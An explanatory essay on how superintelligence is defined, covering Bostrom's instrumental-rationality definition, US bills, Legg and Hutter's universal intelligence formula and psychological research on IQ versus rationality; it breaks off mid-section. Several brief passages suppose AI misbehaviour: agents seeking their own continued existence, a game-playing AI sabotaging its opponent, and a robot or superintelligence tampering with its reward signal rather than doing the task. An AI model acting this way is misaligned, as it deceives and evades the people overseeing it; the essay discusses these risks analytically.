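# Defining Superintelligence: Instrumental Rationality, the Human Baseline and Enhanced Humans

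## What does the definition say, and what are its parts?

Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far more capable than human beings at virtually every kind of thinking. They mostly mean future machines, but some also apply the word to people, supposing that drugs, genetics or electronics could one day improve a human mind enough. The term has lately spread well beyond research. Company heads use it in public essays, members of the US Congress have proposed banning superintelligence, and since September 2026 the US government has used the word as its official term for AI in general.

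By one common definition, a superintelligence is an agent whose instrumental rationality is far beyond that of the smartest possible humans in virtually all domains. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) similarly describes a superintelligent agent "whose instrumental reasoning capacities far exceed those of any human".

The definition has four parts. The quantity it measures is instrumental rationality. Its scope is "virtually all domains", the range of tasks on which a candidate must do well. Its baseline is the smartest possible humans, with whom the candidate is compared, and its margin is "far beyond". Changing any of these parts would change which beings qualify. If the baseline were the average adult, a gifted person might qualify, and if there were no scope requirement, a pocket calculator would.

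### Agents, goals and two kinds of rationality

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. On a generous reading, even a thermostat is an agent, because it reads the temperature and switches on the boiler to keep a room at 20 degrees. A goal is the outcome the agent chooses its actions to achieve. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and other goals as steps towards them, as when someone saves money in order to travel. The definition allows any final goal. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI could in principle be as intelligent as any other.

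Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means that achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Bostrom describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he prefers this sense of "intelligence" because it bears most directly on what a system will do. It takes many cases to tell this skill from luck, because a single result can be misleading. A woman who spends her savings on lottery tickets may win despite her poor method, and a general with a sound plan may lose because of the weather.

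Epistemic rationality, by contrast, means holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. An online essay, *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, connects it with the rules of logic and probability, and connects instrumental rationality with decision theory, the study of how to choose so as to get what one wants. A person can have one without the other. The essay points out that some people would be more likely to reach their goals if they spent less time studying rationality and more time on their social skills. For example, a man who wants more friends might spend every evening at home reading about errors of human judgment. His beliefs about the subject become more accurate, and he has good evidence for each of them, but the reading doesn't help him make friends.

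The gap should narrow at the top of the scale, since an agent that plans well in virtually all domains must know a lot about them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an entry on an AI safety research website, holds a superintelligence to both standards. Nobody should expect to think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chose, or to find a predictable error in its estimates. It may well not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But if a person had reason to think its estimate would be 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are so light, the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate.

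### Scope, and why a chess program fails

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, an event that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists among the early victories of machines over people. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) Today's chess programs meet every part of the definition except scope. They have the goal of checkmate, choose means to that goal with great skill, and far surpass the best human players. But they can only play chess, and could not plan a holiday or comfort someone.

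The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture that a definition of superintelligence has to mention many domains, because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, starting with arithmetic. For this reason, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, exclude two of the company's best-known systems, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A chess program would, however, qualify as a "domain-specific" superintelligence. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom also allows for these, which vastly surpass people in one area and are of no use outside it.

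The scope requirement matters more now than it did in Deep Blue's day, because current AI models are strong in many fields. A system can far outperform experts in mathematics yet do worse than an ordinary adult at other tasks. In 2026, AI constructed a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can grow without limit in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues mention that result but still judge current models "not yet general enough" to count even as artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks.

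Nobody in this literature says how many exceptions "virtually" permits, and MIRI admits that words such as "much" and "practically" in these definitions are vague. Some exceptions are unavoidable. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play always leads to a draw, and a careful child can manage it, so no intellect can do better. Yudkowsky therefore requires a superintelligence to be either far better than all humans in a domain or optimal there. This accounts for tic-tac-toe but leaves no room for ordinary weaknesses, and other authors want some room. Bostrom remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) hints at which domains he would not exempt by naming scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. By that list, a machine that proved theorems brilliantly but could not negotiate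 would fall short.

The same list helps with the awkward case of large organisations. A company takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of profit, so it seems to be an agent in the loose sense, and it can do things that no single person can, such as build an airliner. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community partly because they are not intellects, but this reason is somewhat weaker once the definition refers to agents. He also excludes them because they do many things much worse than one human brain, and this reason still holds. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a conversation in real time.

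Breadth also changes how an agent behaves within a single task. A chess program only selects among legal moves. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that badly wants to win a real game of tic-tac-toe against a person. In theory, it can only draw by playing on the grid, but if it also has superhuman skill at distraction or sabotage, it can use those against its opponent.

Authors disagree widely over the human baseline. Proposals range from the best individual humans to whole research fields working together. The margin, "far beyond", excludes what Yudkowsky calls weakly superhuman performance, where a system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. If a human champion still occasionally wins a game, that is evidence that the system's margin is too small.

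### What the definition leaves open

The definition doesn't specify what the agent is made of. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that his own wording also left this open, so a superintelligence might be a digital computer, a group of networked computers, or brain tissue grown in culture. His *FAQ* (1998), which he posted to a mailing list, adds a human brain with extra circuitry. He also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In a passage from his later book *Superintelligence*, which *AI as IA* quotes, he says he is concerned with the causes and effects of such an intellect and sets aside whether it has experiences, though that might matter greatly for moral questions.

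If performance is all that counts, a person would be a superintelligence, just as a machine would, if drugs, embryo selection or implants raised their ability far enough. According to Bostrom, transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities, tended to want to become superintelligences themselves. They hoped to do this by uploading their minds to computers, or more gradually through nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking), wearable computers and eventually brain implants. MIRI also counts biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces among the possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge described routes through enhanced humans in a 1993 essay.

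Whether any such route could raise a human above the baseline depends on biology and engineering, but also on what "possible" means in "the smartest possible humans". If the phrase includes people who have had every enhancement that could ever work, then no enhanced human can exceed the baseline.

### What hangs on the wording

The problems with using "superintelligence" loosely are easiest to see in forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. How startling that is depends on the definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single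 problem. A machine might meet the first definition well before the second, so two people could predict dates years apart and both be right. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for treating "AGI" and "superintelligence" as interchangeable, and says that projections such as *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, rest on sometimes vague definitions. The criticism seems fair, though the project's newer definition at least fixes the scope and the baseline, leaving only "much" open to dispute.

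The definition has more concrete consequences in law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary requires no margin over human performance, covers a broad range of domains rather than virtually all of them, and does not specify which humans set the standard. This is closer to what researchers call AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale meet the definition. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers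 instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar than matching it.

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also requires only that the AI match humans, in this case across most domains. But it adds two conditions missing from the philosophers' definition. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, and it must have at least the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The wording matters less here, because the bill's duties and fines apply to developers according to how much computing power they use in training, and superintelligence is something the government is to watch for. Both bills cover only AI, so an enhanced human with the same abilities would fall outside them.

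The loosest usage became official on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the same coverage as the existing legal definition of AI and asks for a proposed replacement within 60 days. The existing definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. A chess program such as Deep Blue plausibly fits that definition and would therefore count as a super intelligence. In TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé objected that the term already has a very specific meaning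 among technologists. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

Many arguments about risk rely on only one or two of the definition's parts. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, since these help with almost any goal. This requires an agent to be good at recognising what serves its goals, but not to write better poetry than people do. Yudkowsky therefore expects many AI safety problems to appear before full superintelligence, and he advises writers to name the ability that causes each one. The second test in the Sanders and Casar summary takes a similar approach, covering any AI system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however badly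 it does at everything else.

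## Why do AI researchers define intelligence as skill at reaching goals?

The common definition of superintelligence refers only to skill at reaching goals, whereas in everyday speech an intelligent person is someone who knows a lot, reasons well or learns quickly. The fullest case for measuring intelligence by skill at reaching goals comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists who later worked at Google DeepMind. They developed a formula from definitions that other people had proposed.

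### What some 70 definitions have in common

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring ideas: intelligence is a property of an individual agent that interacts with its environment, it has to do with the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these ideas in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

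Some of the definitions fit this sentence closely. The psychologist Robert Sternberg described intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball. But the word "goal" appears in only two of the 35 definitions from psychologists and none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups, compared with half of those from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own. Most of the rest mention learning, adapting or solving problems. Legg and Hutter read a goal into many of these, arguing that success implies something to succeed at. This is reasonable, but the explicit emphasis on goals comes largely from AI research.

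A few definitions leave out success. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet IQ test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon equated it with knowledge and the capacity for it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reply that Terman's definition only shifts the problem to defining "abstract thinking", and that by Henmon's standard a library might be intelligent. They see intelligence as the combined effect of reasoning, memory and planning. A machine might achieve the same effect through abilities that people lack, so their definition doesn't list any abilities.

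Legg and Hutter also have a practical reason for including goals. An agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no effect on anything. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead proposes measuring the computing capacity that makes success possible, without specifying any goals. But *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks Legg and Hutter's definition among those closest to consensus among researchers, partly because it applies to both people and machines.

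### From a sentence to a formula

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter have an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. They use rewards because a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. The dog always wants more treats, but the trainer can give them for sitting or for fetching. Similarly, the agent always tries to collect reward, and each environment determines what earns it.

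Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads before they settle. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of these have exactly one head, so a player who always guesses one head wins 50 percent of the time.

Legg and Hutter calculate only this case, but they point out that biased coins can change the best guess. Suppose each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. The chance of two heads is then 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), and the chance of exactly one is 32 percent (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a player who always guesses one wins only 32 percent of rounds. A more flexible player could start by guessing one, count the heads, and switch to two once the bias is clear. This player's success rate approaches 64 percent with the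 biased coins and stays at about 50 percent with fair ones.

An agent's score in one environment is V, the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents is better can depend on how much early rewards matter. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, before it finds a way to earn 1.0. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 turns but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid having to weigh early rewards against later ones by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. In the coin game, the share of rounds won can stand in for V.

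For the "wide range of environments", they take every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an environment μ by K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros, for instance, has low complexity despite its length, because a very short program can print it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is the weighted sum of its scores over all these environments:

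Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

As a simplified example, suppose that the shortest program for the fair game has 3 bits and the shortest for the biased game has 5, because it must also specify the bias. Real programs for these games would be much longer. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. Across these two environments, the player who always guesses one scores 0.50/8 + 0.32/32 = 0.0725, and the flexible player scores about 0.50/8 + 0.64/32 = 0.0825.

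The preference for simplicity is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Almost anyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 would say 10. A more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which reasoning well gets a player killed. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and after a dozen rounds any intelligent player will say yes every time. But in round 13 the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Such games do little to distort the overall score, because the program that describes the game needs extra bits for the special rule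 in round 13, and a longer program gives the game less weight.

### What the formula rewards, and why nobody can calculate it

A narrow system scores very badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would rank below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries another at random. Chess is just one environment and has a small weight in the score, while the basic program does slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

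An agent scores higher if it plans ahead. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only its next reward will nearly always stay at the bottom. The better agent climbs only as a means to the larger reward, which is instrumental rationality in a very simple form.

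AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Calculating the score would require finding the shortest program for each environment, which means checking all the shorter programs, and some of those run forever. No general method can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is just slow.

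Researchers can still estimate the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a tiny programming language, threw out those that ran for too long, and used the rest as environments. They tested most of their agents on 10,000 samples. An agent that acted at random scored zero. When the others had enough time to learn, they ranked in the order the researchers expected, with an approximation of AIXI first.

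It is much less clear how a person would score, which is a problem for defining superintelligence by comparison with humans. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether people would even beat some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness mention an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than a simple learning program. They suspect this was because the test environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

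### Bostrom's reasons, and a substitute for the word

Bostrom reached a similar view without the formula, taking intelligence to be "something like instrumental rationality". He doesn't simply say "rationality" because some philosophers use that word in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent.

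Bostrom makes the same point about ethics. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would understand and act on, a machine might lack the faculty this takes and still be extremely good at reaching its goals. So he thinks it would be a mistake to ignore a system because it fails some standard of good sense or morality. This narrow meaning of intelligence also supports his view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

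His remark that a superintelligence could lack full instrumental rationality in some domains is consistent with his equating the two if intelligence is an agent's overall level. An agent could plan brilliantly in science, business and war, be hopeless at planning dinner parties, and still be far more intelligent than any human. Legg and Hutter's sum also allows for this, because high scores in other environments can outweigh low scores in a few. Even AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

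Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, then at MIRI, accepted the idea but wanted a different word. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), they call the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments "optimization power", and a machine with a vast amount of it a "machine superoptimizer". They avoid "intelligence" because it has many competing definitions, the subject has caused bitter arguments, and the word has pleasant associations. Studies have found that people connect intelligence with being careful, efficient and socially competent, and see it as the opposite of being dishonest or unreliable. These associations vary by culture, and Chinese people tend to include modesty and perseverance.

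Muehlhauser and Helm worry that these associations will make people too trusting of intelligent machines. Even the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this pattern may depend on human brains and societies. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to be honest or to stop at a modest number.

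### Does the score depend on the programming language?

The most serious technical objection to the formula is that K, as the length of a program, depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always add a translator to the program. But a difference of only ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

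The coin games show how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the biased game takes 3 bits on a second machine and the fair game takes 5, so the toy weights swap. The table adds a third player, who always guesses two.

| Player | Wins with fair coins | Wins with biased coins | Score if the fair game is simpler | Score if the biased game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one | 50% | 32% | 0.0725 | 0.0556 |
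| Always guesses two | 25% | 64% | 0.0513 | 0.0878 |
| Adapts | about 50% | about 64% | 0.0825 | 0.0956 |

The two inflexible players swap places, while the flexible one stays first. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change this way, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if people use simple reference machines.

Hutter later helped show that the intelligence score depends heavily on how environments are weighted. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter prove that a weighting allowed by the theory can give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Any agent that happens to start with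 the right action then scores above 0.999, and any other scores below 0.001, however clever it is. With a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the top, and an AIXI that relies on a different machine can score close to the bottom. They conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

Defenders reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Veness chose a simple language for their test, the first they tried, and got sensible results that held up when they changed the language slightly. They also argue that a very powerful agent would score highly on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. In the heaven and hell case, practice would reveal which action to avoid. These are fair points, but the evidence comes from variations on a single language, and nobody has found a way to say which machines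 are natural. Accepting only machines that need a short translator to run programs from some standard machine would leave open which standard machine to use, as Leike and Hutter note.

A recent approach uses a language model as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this with a test in which AI systems continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia". The rule might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which is a short description for anything that has learned from human writing, but would take an enormous program on a bare-bones computer. He also counts running time as part of a rule's complexity, which avoids the problem of programs that never finish. When he tested twelve language models, they tended to do worse on the sequences his measure rated harder (a correlation of −0.79). But the measure now depends on human culture,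 which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid, although this may not matter much for comparing machines with people. It also tests only prediction. Legg and Hutter had criticised an earlier version of the test for that reason, because success in the real world takes action as well as insight.

### Are simple worlds more likely?

Even if researchers agree on a machine, it is not obvious that simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They observe that simple and complex things coexist in nature, as when particles make up galaxies and molecules make up mammals.

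They also point out that averaging over possible environments is only one way to handle uncertainty. The maximin rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. These rules can disagree even about the coin game. Suppose a player has one guess and doesn't know whether the coins are fair or biased. Guessing one wins at least 32 percent of the time and guessing two at least 25 percent, so one is the maximin choice. But guessing one could fall 32 percentage points short of the best choice, and guessing two at most 25, so two is the minimax-regret choice. Decision theory doesn't determine which rule is more intelligent, but Legg and Hutter's formula builds in averaging.

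Part of the preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so dividing a finite total weight among infinitely many environments must eventually leave very little for those with long programs. But this doesn't explain why each extra bit should halve the weight, or why the simplest few environments should dominate the score. Dominitz and Manski's objection therefore still applies to the exact formula. They suggest defining intelligence as the ability to draw up a realistic list of the situations one might face, neither too short nor too long. They admit that this moves the vagueness to the word "realistic".

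### Is a reward the same as a goal?

People's goals are mostly about the world. A parent wants a child to be safe, not just to receive a convincing message saying so. In Legg and Hutter's framework, however, an agent wants only the reward signal. Muehlhauser and Helm object that such an agent may take control of the signal instead of doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when a camera shows a tidy room could put a picture of a tidy room in front of the camera. Muehlhauser and Helm regard Legg and Hutter's formula as only a preliminary step, and want a measure that also covers goals about the world. Bostrom's imaginary AI that counts grains of sand has such a goal.

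Legg and Hutter anticipated some of this. They agree that the framework would become meaningless if an agent controlled its own rewards, since a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that observes the world and issues the rewards, but for simplicity they treat that system as part of the environment. This works well for a test in which the agent cannot reach the scoring mechanism. It is less convincing for a superintelligence acting in the world, which might well find a way to tamper with the source of its rewards.

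Muehlhauser and Helm also object that the framework separates the agent from its environment, as though thinking did not happen in a physical world with limited resources. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the resources an agent uses to think. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would even count a machine as intelligent if it looked up every answer in an impossibly large table, as long as it performed well. The separation between agent and environment is a harder problem, because AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world it reasons about. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and cite a 2025 extension that lets an agent reason about a world containing itself and others like it.

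### What DeepMind uses the formula for

Legg and Hutter both helped write that DeepMind report, which uses their measure almost 20 years after they proposed it. The report presents intelligence as a continuous scale that runs from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, the theoretical limit. It doesn't calculate anyone's score, and it describes its use of the measure as "not literal". The measure is needed only to make sense of the idea that intelligence can keep increasing well beyond the human level.

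They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. One remedy they mention is to count only tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would make it easier to compare machines with people, but they say it would also invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that put AIXI at the top of the scale.

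## Do psychologists equate intelligence with rationality?

Psychologists generally don't equate intelligence with instrumental rationality. Bostrom comes close to doing so, and writers on AI sometimes claim that cognitive science as a whole does. Psychologists measure intelligence with IQ tests, and since at least the 1990s they have disagreed about whether a high score means that a person thinks and acts rationally.

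Some of their definitions suggest a close connection. David Wechsler, who developed several widely used IQ tests, described intelligence as a general capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment". In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define it as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and thought, which resembles Legg and Hutter's definition. They require the goal to be novel so that practice isn't mistaken for intelligence. But these definitions don't represent the whole field. In 1986, two researchers asked two dozen experts to define intelligence and got a different answer from each. In the 1990s, 52 professors signed a definition that lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly but doesn't mention goals or rationality.

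### What IQ tests measure

An IQ test is a set of short tests in which every question has an agreed right answer. People might have to choose the shape that completes a pattern, repeat a string of digits, or pick the correct meaning of "ambiguous". The usual scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points. About 2 percent of people score above 130.

It makes sense to combine such different tasks because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern more than a century ago and explained it by a common factor, now called the general intelligence factor or g. Researchers express the strength of such links as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn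 and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.66 between completing visual patterns and continuing number series. Completing patterns also correlated at 0.48 with remembering letters while solving equations, which is a very different task.

Stanovich and West (2014) argue in *What intelligence tests miss* that IQ tests leave out part of thinking itself. This complaint is more basic than those of critics who say the tests neglect things like empathy, motivation and social skill. Such critics often reinforce the assumption that IQ tests cover almost all of thinking, which is a natural assumption because mental skills unrelated to g are rare.

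### What Stanovich and West think is missing

Keith Stanovich and Richard West study both instrumental and epistemic rationality through the errors that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. These errors include giving too much weight to short-term rewards and changing one's preference when the same options are worded differently. IQ tests contain no questions about these errors. Stanovich coined the term "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence.

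One of their problems concerns a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus in people who have it, but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of people who don't. If a person picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

The right answer is about 2 percent, but the most common answer is 95 percent. Out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 (5 percent) also test positive, so only 1 of the 51 positive results is correct. A patient who believes the figure is 95 percent might agree to a risky treatment that they almost certainly don't need.

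The virus problem is hard for anyone who hasn't learned to reason about probabilities, but another of their examples requires almost no knowledge. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 in total, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 pence, but many people say 10 pence, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. The question comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Shane Frederick, who designed the test, found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard also said 10 pence.

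Those students could do the arithmetic, but they went wrong because they didn't check the first answer that came to mind. An IQ test is unlikely to reveal this habit, since its questions seldom have such a tempting wrong answer, and people taking it know they should try hard. Gignac and Szodorai likewise say that intelligence is what people can do at their best, which may differ from what they usually do. They cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity.

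*On the distinction between rationality and intelligence* (2012) explains the difference with a three-part model of the mind. The first part is a set of fast, automatic processes, such as the one that suggests 10 pence. The second is the capacity for slow, deliberate reasoning, which is what IQ tests mainly measure. The third is the set of dispositions that determine when a person bothers to use that capacity. On this view, a person with a great capacity for reasoning could still act irrationally because they seldom use it.

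### How strongly do the two go together?

Even if IQ tests don't ask about rational thinking, they might measure it indirectly if the people with the highest scores are also the most rational. Stanovich and West report that intelligence correlates at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 with many tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring those correlations shows that intelligence can account for only 4 to 12 percent of the variation in scores on these tasks.

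The link is weaker still for some errors, such as myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions. For instance, a supporter of gun control might look for flaws in a study only when its results count against gun control. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) conclude in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. In university samples, students with higher IQs were no less prone to it.

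Intelligence also does little to stop the wording of a question from swaying people when each person sees only one version. Suppose researchers tell half of a group that 90 percent of patients survive an operation, and the other half that 10 percent die. The operation will probably sound better to the people who hear about survival, though the facts are the same. A clever person might notice this if they saw both descriptions, but nobody in this experiment does. Stanovich and West found that effects of this kind are largely independent of intelligence.

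This evidence has some weaknesses. University students have mostly done well on similar tests already, so their scores fall within a narrow range, which tends to shrink correlations. Stanovich and West reply that even after correcting for this, a person's intelligence and rationality could still differ greatly. Much of the evidence also concerns beliefs more than actions. Stanovich and West list myside bias, and the neglect of background rates that misleads people in the virus problem, as failures of epistemic rationality. Poor beliefs often lead to poor choices, but the evidence on myside bias bears only indirectly on the instrumental rationality in the definition of superintelligence. The operation example is more relevant because the wording changes what people choose.

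### What happens when the rationality test is longer?

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined 20 subtests into one test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which they presented in the book *The Rationality Quotient*. In a review of the book, Ritchie (2017) noted that their own data seemed to undermine their argument, because the total CART score correlated at 0.695 with a short set of ordinary cognitive tests (analogies, antonyms and a word checklist).

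This is much higher than 0.20 to 0.35, but the two findings are compatible. A single short task is a noisy measure, and much of the noise cancels out when researchers add up scores from many tasks. Suppose each of 20 subtests correlated at 0.3 with an IQ test and at 0.15 with every other subtest. Their total score would correlate with the IQ test at 0.68. So intelligence could be a poor guide to how someone will do on one rationality problem, as Stanovich and West claim, and still be a fairly good guide to their overall performance, as Ritchie claims.

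Ritchie mistakenly writes that the CART shares over two thirds of its variance with the cognitive tests. Squaring the correlation of 0.695 gives 48 percent, and he also gives the correct figure of nearly 50 percent. He expects that a fuller IQ test and better statistical methods would raise that figure. The correlation between the two total scores doesn't show what explains the other half of the variation in the CART. Some of it could be a real skill that IQ tests miss, and some could be measurement error. Ritchie accepts that there is "still room for smart people to do stupid things".

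He also complains that the book deliberately leaves out the question of whether the CART predicts anything important that an IQ test doesn't. Without evidence that it does, "rationality" might just be a new name for something psychologists already measure. Burgoyne and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind for another test, a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and others. In that study, people who did worse on a test of decision-making tended to report more bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers accounted for their reasoning ability.

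### Is there a separate rationality factor?

Burgoyne and colleagues tried to separate real differences from measurement error. They gave 331 people from Georgia Tech and the Atlanta area ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. About half had never been to college, so the sample was more varied than a typical group of students. The researchers then estimated "latent" factors, which represent what several tests have in common and so largely exclude the random errors of individual tests.

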